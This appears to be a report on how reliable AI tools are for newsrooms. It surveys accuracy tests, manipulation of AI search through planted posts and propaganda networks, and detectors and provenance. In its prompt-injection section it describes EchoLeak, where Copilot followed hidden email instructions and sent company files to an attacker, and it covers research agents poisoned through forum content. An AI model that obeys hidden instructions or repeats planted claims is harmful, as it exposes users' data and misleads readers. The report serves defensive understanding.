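The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested more recent models for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in 2026. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. The chatbots were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Unlike a single round of questions, daily testing can catch answers that change when the facts have not.

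Full Fact found that the models answered many of the questions accurately. None repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions, such as those on voter ID and asylum support. But some gave old figures or policies as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. A local newspaper that relied on such an answer could tell readers in Cardiff that they can claim a benefit available only in England.

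A second exercise by the same charity produced a less reassuring result. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that were circulating online at the time, and several repeated the misinformation, both before and after Full Fact had published its corrections. The two results are compatible. Voter ID has a long public record for a model to draw on, while a false claim from this morning may have no reliable page against it yet. (Propaganda is a partly separate problem; in a test by the American broadcaster NPR, Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, found that chatbots mostly debunked false claims from foreign states, while AI search summaries did worse.)

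The clearest before-and-after comparison on newer models tested AI Overviews, the answers that Google displays above its search results. The start-up Oumi, working for the New York Times, ran SimpleQA's short factual questions through Google Search and recorded the overviews and the pages they linked to. It used GPT-5 to check whether each answer was right and its own model to check whether the linked pages supported each sentence. Oumi checked both models' accuracy by hand and adjusted the totals for their errors.

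Google's AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, when they ran on Gemini 3. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that over the same period, the share of correct answers that the links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these figures shows that the share of all answers that were both right and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%. This may be because a model with more knowledge relies less on the pages it links to.

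These results mean that a reporter is less likely than before to get a wrong answer, but also less able to confirm a correct one by following the links. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

Google said that the study had "serious holes" and argued that an artificial set of questions does not represent what people search for. Maarten Sap, who works on language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, called the point "somewhat valid" in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), but defended tests by outsiders. SimpleQA's compilers kept only questions that had made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate, which should make the test harder than everyday searching. However, they also required answers that never change, which excludes most news and makes the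 test too easy to represent questions about recent events. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the set is faulty, so part of the remaining 9% may not be Google's error.

In the same story, syndicated in the Miami Herald, the New York Times multiplied the error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year to estimate tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The true number is probably large, but this is a poor way to estimate it because it assumes that every search produces an overview and that ordinary searches are as difficult as SimpleQA questions.

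### Questions about a reporter's own documents

Investigative reporters often need answers from files they have already collected. Hagar and colleagues, who described how AI tools restate opinions as fact, also counted the errors in the tools' answers to questions about such files. They used 300 documents on the TikTok dispute, including 150 news articles and 145 legal documents. Their five questions ranged from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a detailed one about evidence in particular court cases. In July and August 2025 they put each question to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers, with 10, 100 and 300 documents loaded. ChatGPT accepted no more than 100 documents, so it should have produced 10 answers and the other two tools 15 each.

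One author checked the 40 answers sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 of them (30%). The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. Most of the errors were overinterpretation or attribution loss, but a few were worse. ChatGPT described a TikTok ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

The paper's counts for Gemini and ChatGPT contradict its design. The results section lists four faulty answers out of 10 for Gemini and six out of 15 for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was the tool with 10 answers. The two labels were most likely swapped. Hagar and colleagues also report that a faulty answer contained an average of 4 hallucinations for Gemini, 1.5 for ChatGPT and 3 for NotebookLM, and that five "alarming" hallucinations made up 14% of the total, which implies about 36 altogether. Six faulty Gemini answers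 and four from ChatGPT bring the total to exactly 36, whereas the printed counts bring it to 31. The error matters little because the share of faulty answers is 40% for both Gemini and ChatGPT either way.

The small sample is a more serious limitation. With 12 of 40 answers faulty, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. NotebookLM's advantage is suggestive, but if all three tools were equally reliable, it would do this well or better by chance about 7% of the time. Its citations may explain the advantage, though ChatGPT also retrieved passages from the documents and did no better than Gemini, which processed all the documents at once.

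Having a single annotator matters more here than it would in a test of birthdays, because two careful people may well disagree on whether "written for a general audience" is a hallucination or a reasonable description of a newspaper article. With one annotator, there is no way to measure how often that would happen. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study, so the 40% is out of date. The newer models may well make the same types of error, but someone would have to repeat the test to find out.

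### How often models guess

When neither the documents nor the web contains the answer, the model should say so rather than guess. AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong guesses, measures a model's tendency to guess on questions about law, health, business and other subjects. It tests what a model remembers and does not cover the day's news. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions that had become too easy or were already public, so earlier scores are not comparable with later ones.

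On the revised test, the published guessing rates of leading models range from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra's figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate leaves out every question that a model answers correctly, so 59% of Astra's answers are not necessarily wrong. The table shows the difference for four models. Its figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the firm's current list, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, or are calculated from them.

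| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Guessing rate | Score if a mistake costs 1 point | Score if a mistake costs 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | about 30 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 | about −90 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 | about −30 |

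Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the firm's scale, where a mistake costs one point, and also the highest guessing rate in the table. It knows so much that it has relatively few occasions to guess. If a mistake costs nine points, which makes guessing worthwhile only for a model that is at least 90% sure, Gemini 4 Argon comes first. (The models might decline more often if their instructions stated the heavier penalty, so the last column is only a rough guide.)

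The better choice of model depends on whether someone checks its answers. A reporter who will confirm every fact by phone may prefer Fable, because it gives her the right lead 79% of the time and a wrong lead wastes only a phone call. An outlet that publishes without review should prefer Argon, which leaves about half the questions unanswered but is wrong in only about 4% of the answers it gives, compared with about 13% for Fable.

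Gemini was the worst of the four assistants in the EBU's test, but in these results Google's newest models guess the least. A newsroom that avoids Gemini because of its 2025 results is relying on outdated evidence. However, Gemini's main fault then was bad sourcing, which a test of memory does not measure. The links in Google's AI Overviews also got worse between Gemini 2 and Gemini 3.

Newer models are not always more cautious, either. GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 50% in October, and its successor had a rate of 59% on the same questions. Settings can also matter. Gemini 4 Carbon has a guessing rate of 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort. An editor who reads that "Gemini" or "ChatGPT" did well in a test needs to know which version and setting the testers used, and whether her own software uses the same ones.

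A newsroom may not have time to finish testing a model before it is replaced. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). A newsroom that had begun a fifteen-day check of GPT-6 Sol's summaries at its release would have been less than halfway through. The replacement gave more correct answers and had a guessing rate of 54%, down from 60%, on the older set of questions.

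### Transcripts and translations

Testers usually measure the accuracy of transcription software by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The rate is easy to compute, but it treats every word alike, which is a problem for journalism. A two-hour council meeting might contain 18,000 words. If the software drops only "postponing" from "we are postponing closing the pool", the word error rate is below 0.01%, but a story based on the transcript would report the opposite of what was said. Dropping "the" 180 times would produce a much higher error rate, 1%, without misleading anyone.

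A newsroom testing its own transcription software should count errors in names, numbers, negatives and quotations separately. It should test the software on its own recordings, because a low error rate on clear studio speech is a poor guide to accuracy in an echoing council hall where people interrupt one another and some sit far from the microphone.

Common automatic scores for translation have a similar weakness. They are higher when the software's version shares more words and phrases with a human translator's. A translation that drops the word "not" can therefore still score well, while a good translation in different words can score poorly. Human graders who know both languages avoid this problem, but they cost more, and a newsroom that translates an article because nobody there reads the language may not have one.

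Translation software can also lose attribution. German newspapers often mark reported speech only by the form of the verb. In "Das Bad werde sich nie rechnen", the form "werde" shows that the newspaper is reporting someone else's claim that the pool will never pay for itself. English has no equivalent form, so a translator has to add "she said". Software that translates the sentence word for word produces a fluent statement of fact, and an editor who reads only the English cannot see that the attribution is missing.

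## Tests of how outsiders can manipulate the systems

One false detail in a question can make a chatbot much less accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots with web search multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had just published. Over four days, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 correctly answered between 88% and 96% of the questions on American and Canadian news. The researchers then altered one detail in each question, for instance by crediting a statistic to the wrong organisation, and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". Grok 4 got 70% of the altered questions right, Claude 46%, and GPT-5 19%, which is little better than picking at random.

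The test format probably exaggerates the drop, because some of the wrong options matched the original article word for word. Claude's reasoning flagged 78% of the false details, but it often chose a wrong option anyway. In a normal conversation, those doubts might have warned the user. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all four. Despite these limits, the four models' scores were 8 points apart on the ordinary questions and 51 points apart on the altered ones, so the ordinary scores were of little use in predicting how the models would handle altered questions.

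An attacker can send only the kind of document that a system handles worst. Suppose a newsroom's summariser handles 99 kinds of document perfectly but always misreads a hundredth kind, scanned letters. It would score 99% on a test with equal numbers of each kind, but an outsider who discovered the weakness could succeed every time by sending a scanned letter. An attacker can also repeat a trick that rarely works. If it works on one email in a hundred and each attempt is independent, sending 300 emails gives a 95% chance of at least one success.

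An attacker can also choose which language to use. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading chatbots in seven languages. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the responses either contained a false claim or gave no answer, and false claims were more common than in English. A useful security test therefore reports the worst result as well as the average, and lets testers change their approach when the first one fails.

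### Content planted for AI assistants

Planted content is material put online so that AI systems will find and repeat it. An assistant with web search answers a news question from a limited number of pages, so anyone who writes one of those pages can affect the answer without breaking into anything.

In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested whether he could manipulate AI tools by publishing an article on his personal website that called him a world-champion hot-dog eater. By the next day ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. He chose a subject with almost no competing articles, so his test shows that the method can work but not how often.

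*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether public posts could introduce invented information into AI search answers. The researchers invented a concept, confirmed that ten AI search services had no information about it, and posted articles about it on nine public platforms. Eight of the ten services cited the articles within a week. The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented topics and fewer posts, and nine of the ten topics reached at least one service. Of 2,100 answers, 32% cited the posts and 29% contained a distinctive detail that the researchers had planted.

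Planting claims was much harder on a subject that people already discussed. Once a service had begun to cite the posts about the invented concept, 63% of its answers cited them and 32% repeated a planted detail. For an opinion on an existing topic, the figures were 19% and 3.5%. The kind of question also differed, so competition from other pages may not explain the whole difference. A service can also cite a planted post without repeating its claims. After it began citing the posts about the invented concept, Perplexity cited them in 37% of its answers but repeated none of the planted details.

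The researchers deleted all the posts after eleven days, but the Chinese assistant Doubao was still citing them when the test ended four days later. Assistants may likewise keep repeating a false page about a council's swimming pool for days after the council gets it taken down.

This also happens outside research. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that, according to moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking, sellers of peptides and hormone treatments have been covertly spamming the forum to get their posts into chatbots' answers. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 for a similar service. The vendor published 13 posts about an invented research topic, and one AI search service cited a post within an hour. A single purchase is little evidence of how often such services succeed.

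### The dispute over Russian propaganda

The Pravda network is the case of planted news that has attracted the most attention. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into the training data of language models than to reach human readers. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. It found in March 2025 that they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers.

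*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a paper in Harvard's Misinformation Review, disputes this figure. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up claims chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. In their own audit, researchers in Britain and Switzerland repeatedly put 13 prompts to four chatbots. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the Pravda citations came in response to narrow questions about details mainstream outlets had not covered. The paper concludes that the main cause is probably "data voids", subjects with little reliable information, and that there is little evidence of successful manipulation.

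Neither the 5% nor the 33% is a general error rate. The 416 answers come from only 13 prompts, three of them about falsehoods that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and a different set of prompts could have produced a very different figure. The two explanations are also compatible, because an attacker can create a data void by inventing a subject, as Liu and colleagues did, although voids also occur in local news without an attacker.

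The explanations lead to different remedies. If the network works mainly through training data, developers can filter its content out, as TildeOpen's developers did. But an assistant that searches the live web can still find the network's sites. If data voids are the main problem, reliable coverage of neglected subjects should help more.

NewsGuard also runs regular audits on false claims from many sources. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that chatbots repeated such claims in 35% of their responses in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share of responses that debunked the claim rose from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots did answer, the share with a false claim rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than the near doubling across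 all questions.

These audits are too small to show a monthly trend. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a failure rate, which includes refusals, of 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July. The rate was 35% in August. Much of this variation probably comes from the choice of claims, since a round may use as few as ten. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that chatbots repeated false claims in more than 28% of cases in January 2026. Results vary more between chatbots than between months. Euronews (2025) gave the August 2025 rate as 10% for Claude and 46% for Perplexity, which had repeated no false claims a year before.

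NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots handled false claims better than AI search summaries did. NPR and NewsGuard turned 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran into 30 questions, half neutral and half assuming that the falsehood was true. In July 2026, six chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search results. The AI summaries failed more often than search results, and Microsoft Bing's failed in most cases. The stories had been circulating for up to seven months and NewsGuard had already checked them, so the test is weaker evidence of how the systems handle a false claim in its first hours.

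### Research agents and editable pages

Research agents run many searches and write a report with citations. They often return to the same few pages, so reading more sources may protect them less against false information than it should. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested what happens when one of those pages is a forum thread that anyone can add to. They altered the search results before they reached three open-source agents, so no false text appeared on the real web.

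The researchers added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to a single search result. Across questions on 11 consumer topics, the agents received the altered result in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. The invented name appeared in 22% to 37% of all reports, and in 38% to 51% of reports from runs in which the agent received the altered result. These agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and none of the questions concerned news. Zhang and colleagues could not test the commercial agents without planting falsehoods on the live web. They found, however, that forums and similar sites made up 12% of the citations from Google's agent and only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's, so exposure to this kind of manipulation probably varies a lot between agents.

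Blocking eight such sites stopped the attack and barely lowered the reports' average quality score, from 4.30 to 4.26 on an automatic five-point scale. The researchers think the scale misses some of what was lost, such as first-hand experience. Blocking may therefore suit a newsroom that wants background facts better than a reporter looking for witnesses.

ProPublica's reporters were investigating a Texas oil refinery start-up when they found the website of a related company. The site claimed 850 employees and storage sites around the world, and Google's AI Overview described the business as genuine. The reporters could find no trace of the executives, the phone numbers were dead, and someone had registered the site that year through an AI website builder. The company existed on paper, but the content of its website was apparently made up. Nobody knows who made the site or why, so it may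 not have been an attempt to deceive an AI system. A block list would not have helped the reporters, but their own checks worked because they did not depend on the website or on Google's summary of it.

Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers, though Google says this only clarifies existing rules. The policy gives Google grounds to act once it has identified a page as spam, but by then an assistant may already have repeated the page's claims.

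### Instructions hidden in documents

In prompt injection, an attacker tries to get an AI system to follow his instructions, rather than to accept a false statement as with planted content. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, explains why this is hard to prevent. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop it by keeping commands and data apart. A language model doesn't keep them apart, because it receives the newsroom's request and an outsider's document as one string of tokens. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

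Developers can still make the attack harder by training models to give priority to the operator's instructions, marking outside text as data, or scanning it for suspicious wording. Published results can overstate how well these defences work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. These were laboratory tests, and an outsider attacking a commercial product would usually know less about the system.

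Journalists are more exposed to prompt injection than most office workers because their job involves opening material from strangers. A press release, a leaked file or an email to the tip line may come from someone with a strong interest in the story. Nobody appears to have published a test of prompt injection on a working newsroom's own system, so its success rate there is unknown.

The nearest evidence comes from office software. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. As Hive Security describes it, an attacker sent an email containing hidden instructions. The user never opened the email, but Copilot read it while summarising the mailbox, followed the instructions, and sent files from the company's storage to the attacker. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, and there is no public evidence that anyone used it in a real attack.

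A similar flaw in a newsroom could expose a confidential source. If a reporter keeps her notes on a whistleblower in an account that an AI assistant can search, the company she is investigating might get the source's name by sending one email, even if the newsroom reviews the assistant's drafts.

The best defence is to limit what the system can do after something has fooled it. David C recommends that a model processing text from an outsider should have no more privileges than that outsider. For example, a tool that summarises emails from the public should not be able to search the reporter's files or send anything. A hidden instruction could still corrupt the summary, which an editor may catch, but it could not expose the reporter's source. This rule is inconvenient because people buy AI agents largely to read messages, find files and act on them.

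The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American group that trains journalists in digital security, advises them to keep AI agents off any device or network that handles highly sensitive information. The Hacker News reported in *New ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Limits Tools That Could Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) that OpenAI introduced a Lockdown Mode for personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. The mode limits the tools that an injected instruction could use to send data out, but the instruction could still add a false sentence to a summary without them.

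Confidential material can also leak without an attack on the newsroom. Cloud services may keep what users upload, and the foundation counts source recordings and transcripts among the risky kinds of data. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the Associated Press urges its journalists not to put confidential material into AI tools. The Review considers a model on the newsroom's own computer the safest option for unpublished drafts. A local model keeps the files away from a supplier but can still follow a hidden instruction, so newsrooms need to set the same limits on what it can read and send.

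### Detectors for fakes and AI text

Newsrooms can also use AI to check whether a video, photo or text is AI-generated. A detector learns statistical differences between known fakes and genuine material. It does well on fakes like those in its training data, but a new generator may leave different traces, and compression or cropping can erase the traces it learned to detect.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of performance, open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than they had on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better but did not match the estimated accuracy of human forensic analysts. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since then, so the exact figures matter less now than the broader point that a detector's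 score on older fakes is weak evidence of how well it will detect newer ones.

AI-text detectors also struggle with short or mixed text. Zhang and colleagues tried three detection methods on 300 genuine search snippets and 300 with an AI-written sentence planted at the end. The methods scored between 0.62 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Snippets give a detector much less text to analyse than whole articles do. Two of the methods also look for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and the planted sentences were more fluent than the forum posts around them. A filter that removed the oddest text would therefore have deleted real people's comments and kept the planted advertisement.

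False alarms can do as much harm as missed fakes. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven detectors wrongly attributed an average of 61% of essays by foreign learners of English to AI. Those detectors are old, but an editor should still ask how well a current detector performs on writers like her own freelancers before accusing anyone.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 photos from readers, of which 20 are fake, and its detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine photos. It flags 18 fakes and 49 genuine photos, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms are wrong, and two fakes get through. Someone with access to the same detector can raise a fake's chance of getting through above this 10% average by testing several fakes first and sending only one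 that passes.

Fact-checkers often leave open whether AI was involved in a piece of disinformation. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) covers 112 articles by Full Fact, from January 2025 to March 2026, that raised the possibility of AI involvement. The fact-checkers were certain of it in 33 cases and almost certain in another 13. In the other 66, they used weaker wording or did not assess the likelihood. Those 66 cases should not be counted as failures, because a fact-checker can refute a claim without knowing how someone made the picture. For example, if a photo is said to show protesters at last night's council meeting but the hall has the wrong windows, a newsroom can reject the photo whether it is AI-generated or just old.

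The published error rates come from sets of files that researchers assembled. None appears to come from a busy newsroom verification desk, where staff use a detector alongside phone calls, maps and other footage.

### What a signature proves

A provenance record documents genuine material. Under C2PA, the main technical standard, a camera or editing program computes a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching certificate to check that the file has not changed since. A valid signature proves that a device or program holding that key signed this exact file. However, a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged event or of another picture, so the signature cannot establish that the scene was real.

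A camera's digital signature is also reliable only if the camera itself is secure. In September 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that Nikon's Z6III could sign a picture it had not taken. The camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine an unsigned image with a new exposure and sign the result as authentic. Nikon suspended its authenticity service and revoked the certificates it had issued. No one is known to have used the flaw in a published news photo. The revocation also affected honest photographers, because software that checks for revoked certificates could no longer confirm that their signed pictures were genuine.

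A missing provenance record proves very little, because most genuine photos have never had one and many websites remove the data when someone uploads a file. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was not real, and it did so in the description, where few would look. A newsroom avoids this problem when it receives the original file from the photographer, but usually not when it finds the picture on social media.

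Some AI generators add a watermark, a pattern of small changes throughout an image, sound or text that people don't notice but a matching program can detect. The watermark is meant to survive later changes to the content. It can only identify output from generators that add one, and attackers can remove it. In a laboratory attack, *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) altered watermarked images without access to the detector or knowledge of the watermarking scheme. This reduced the best detection rate for the sturdiest type of watermark to 43%.

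Forgery is a separate danger because if someone can copy a watermark onto a genuine photo, a politician could dismiss real evidence as AI-generated. Editors therefore have good reason to ask where a file came from, whether or not they find a watermark.

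## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Human review reduces the number of faulty stories only if reviewers notice the faults. No published experiment appears to have measured how many AI errors working editors catch at their normal workload, though many managers assume that editors will notice them. One manager at the Norwegian broadcaster TV2 told Reisjå and Løvlie that he trusted good, critical journalists and editors to see through AI-produced content. Researchers have tested teachers, doctors and paid volunteers on similar tasks, and one small study followed journalists.

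### Journalists who filmed an AI's mistakes

*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) studied five student journalists who used ReelFramer, a tool that turns a written news article into a script for a short role-play video. The students edited the scripts, acted them out and submitted the videos to an editor. Of the 26 first versions, three were ready to publish, 12 needed a complete reshoot and 11 needed smaller changes.

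The editor attributed 11 of the 15 major problems and 15 of the 19 minor ones to the AI. The AI had drafted most of the scripts, so that split means little. It is more worrying that the students had spoken the faulty lines on camera. One script contained the phrase "a little bird told me", which is not an acceptable attribution in a news story. When the researchers asked why such phrases had stayed in, the typical answer was "I guess it seemed OK." Professional journalists who used the tool also accepted its errors.

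Most of the problems concerned tone, length or clarity, and few concerned facts. The study had no group working without the tool, and its catch rate is unknown because nobody counted what the editor missed. The students did improve. All five had to fully reshoot their first video, and two later submitted videos that needed no changes.

### Experts who receive faulty advice

Experts may correct only part of an error even when they have all the information they need to spot it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a student's work, already marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could work out that the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an AI system had.

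When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark, and those who thought it came from AI ended up 1.59 points away, which is 14% further. (The paper's headline figure of 22% comes from a regression with statistical controls.) When the mark was too high, the label made no detectable difference. The AI label therefore mattered less than the mark itself. Both groups of teachers removed only about half of the three-point error in the low marks, which they could have found by addition.

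Doctors trained to judge AI advice still did worse when it contained errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three altered cases, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would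 have done better alone.

Some reviewers do much better at catching errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with AMIE, Google's medical model. They reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses and usually identified them, and together the cardiologists and AI produced fewer errors overall. Because the cardiologists reported the 6.5% themselves, it excludes any hallucinations they missed. According to *For the record*, a review of speech-recognition software in healthcare, human review also cut the rate of clinically significant errors in medical notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

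One possible reason for the difference is that some reviewers know the facts independently of the AI. A doctor correcting the note of her own consultation remembers what the patient said, and a reporter who attended a council meeting remembers the vote. An editor who did not attend has only the draft unless she opens the recording.

### Checking sentences written by AI

Fact-checking is closer to an editor's work than diagnosis is. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), paid participants who could search the web judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among five or six of them was right 80.6%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine scored 87.7%.

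The volunteers beat the AI only where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, about 15% of the total, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the volunteers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. When people decided those sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when the people could also see search results and quotations that the AI had found. This reduced the share of wrong verdicts from 12.3% for the AI alone to 8.7%, a drop of less than a third, and required several people to judge each of the 280 sentences.

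This is a decent argument for sending editors only the doubtful items instead of everything. It depends on the AI being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, as it was here. Editors would never see errors the AI makes confidently. The scores also combine missed errors with false alarms, so none of them measures the share of errors caught.

### Whether people improve on the AI

If an AI is better than the person checking it, the reviewer's changes might make its work worse. The broadest evidence gives some support to this worry. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working separately. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the results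 in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. Where people were better than the AI, the combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone, and where the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone. The average loss did not appear in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 taken alone, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, so it was reasonable to hope that newer systems had solved the problem.

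Later work suggests that they have not. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI using almost entirely different studies. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, which puts the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted ones. Similarly, Conner-Simons, in *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes an MIT Media Lab study in which 67 people were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news with a chatbot's help. But in the *AutoAnalysis* data, people with AI still scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

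That last figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. It may also be slightly too pessimistic, because the researchers identified the better performer after seeing the scores, so lucky results inflate the score that the combination has to beat. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

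These results are the strongest experimental support for full reliance, and they should worry a publisher whose editors rewrite accurate AI summaries. They don't show that full reliance is best, because they compare average performance, and a newsroom could reasonably accept slightly worse summaries to stop one very harmful error. Many of the experiments also had a person make a decision with AI advice, which is a different task from stopping bad AI drafts. Combinations of people and AI tended to do better when each handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation across studies, and other features of those studies may explain it.

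### What changes the catch rate

Reviewers who know the subject well are much better at catching AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, the drop was smaller but still large, from 82.3% to 45.5%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a test of 20 trainee radiologists at two levels of training. It also found much less automation bias in the more advanced group, though the sample is too small to estimate the difference reliably.

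General education and familiarity with technology seem to protect people less. Among the Greek teachers, the younger, highly educated and technologically confident ones deferred most to the AI's harsh mark. The kind of expertise may also affect which errors remain. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares specialised translations edited by professional translators with those edited by experts in language technology. Awkward style was the second most frequent error in the experts' versions and the seventh in the translators'. These rankings do not show how many errors either group removed.

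Reviewers cannot reliably recognise AI text, either. In a test described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, 49 health professionals read 20 messages to patients, ten written by GPT and ten by doctors. They correctly identified 73% of the AI's messages but only 50% of the doctors'. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites similar mistakes by peer reviewers of research papers. Editors who should read AI drafts more closely therefore need those drafts to be labelled, although the teachers' results suggest that a label can also increase deference.

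#### Sources and explanations

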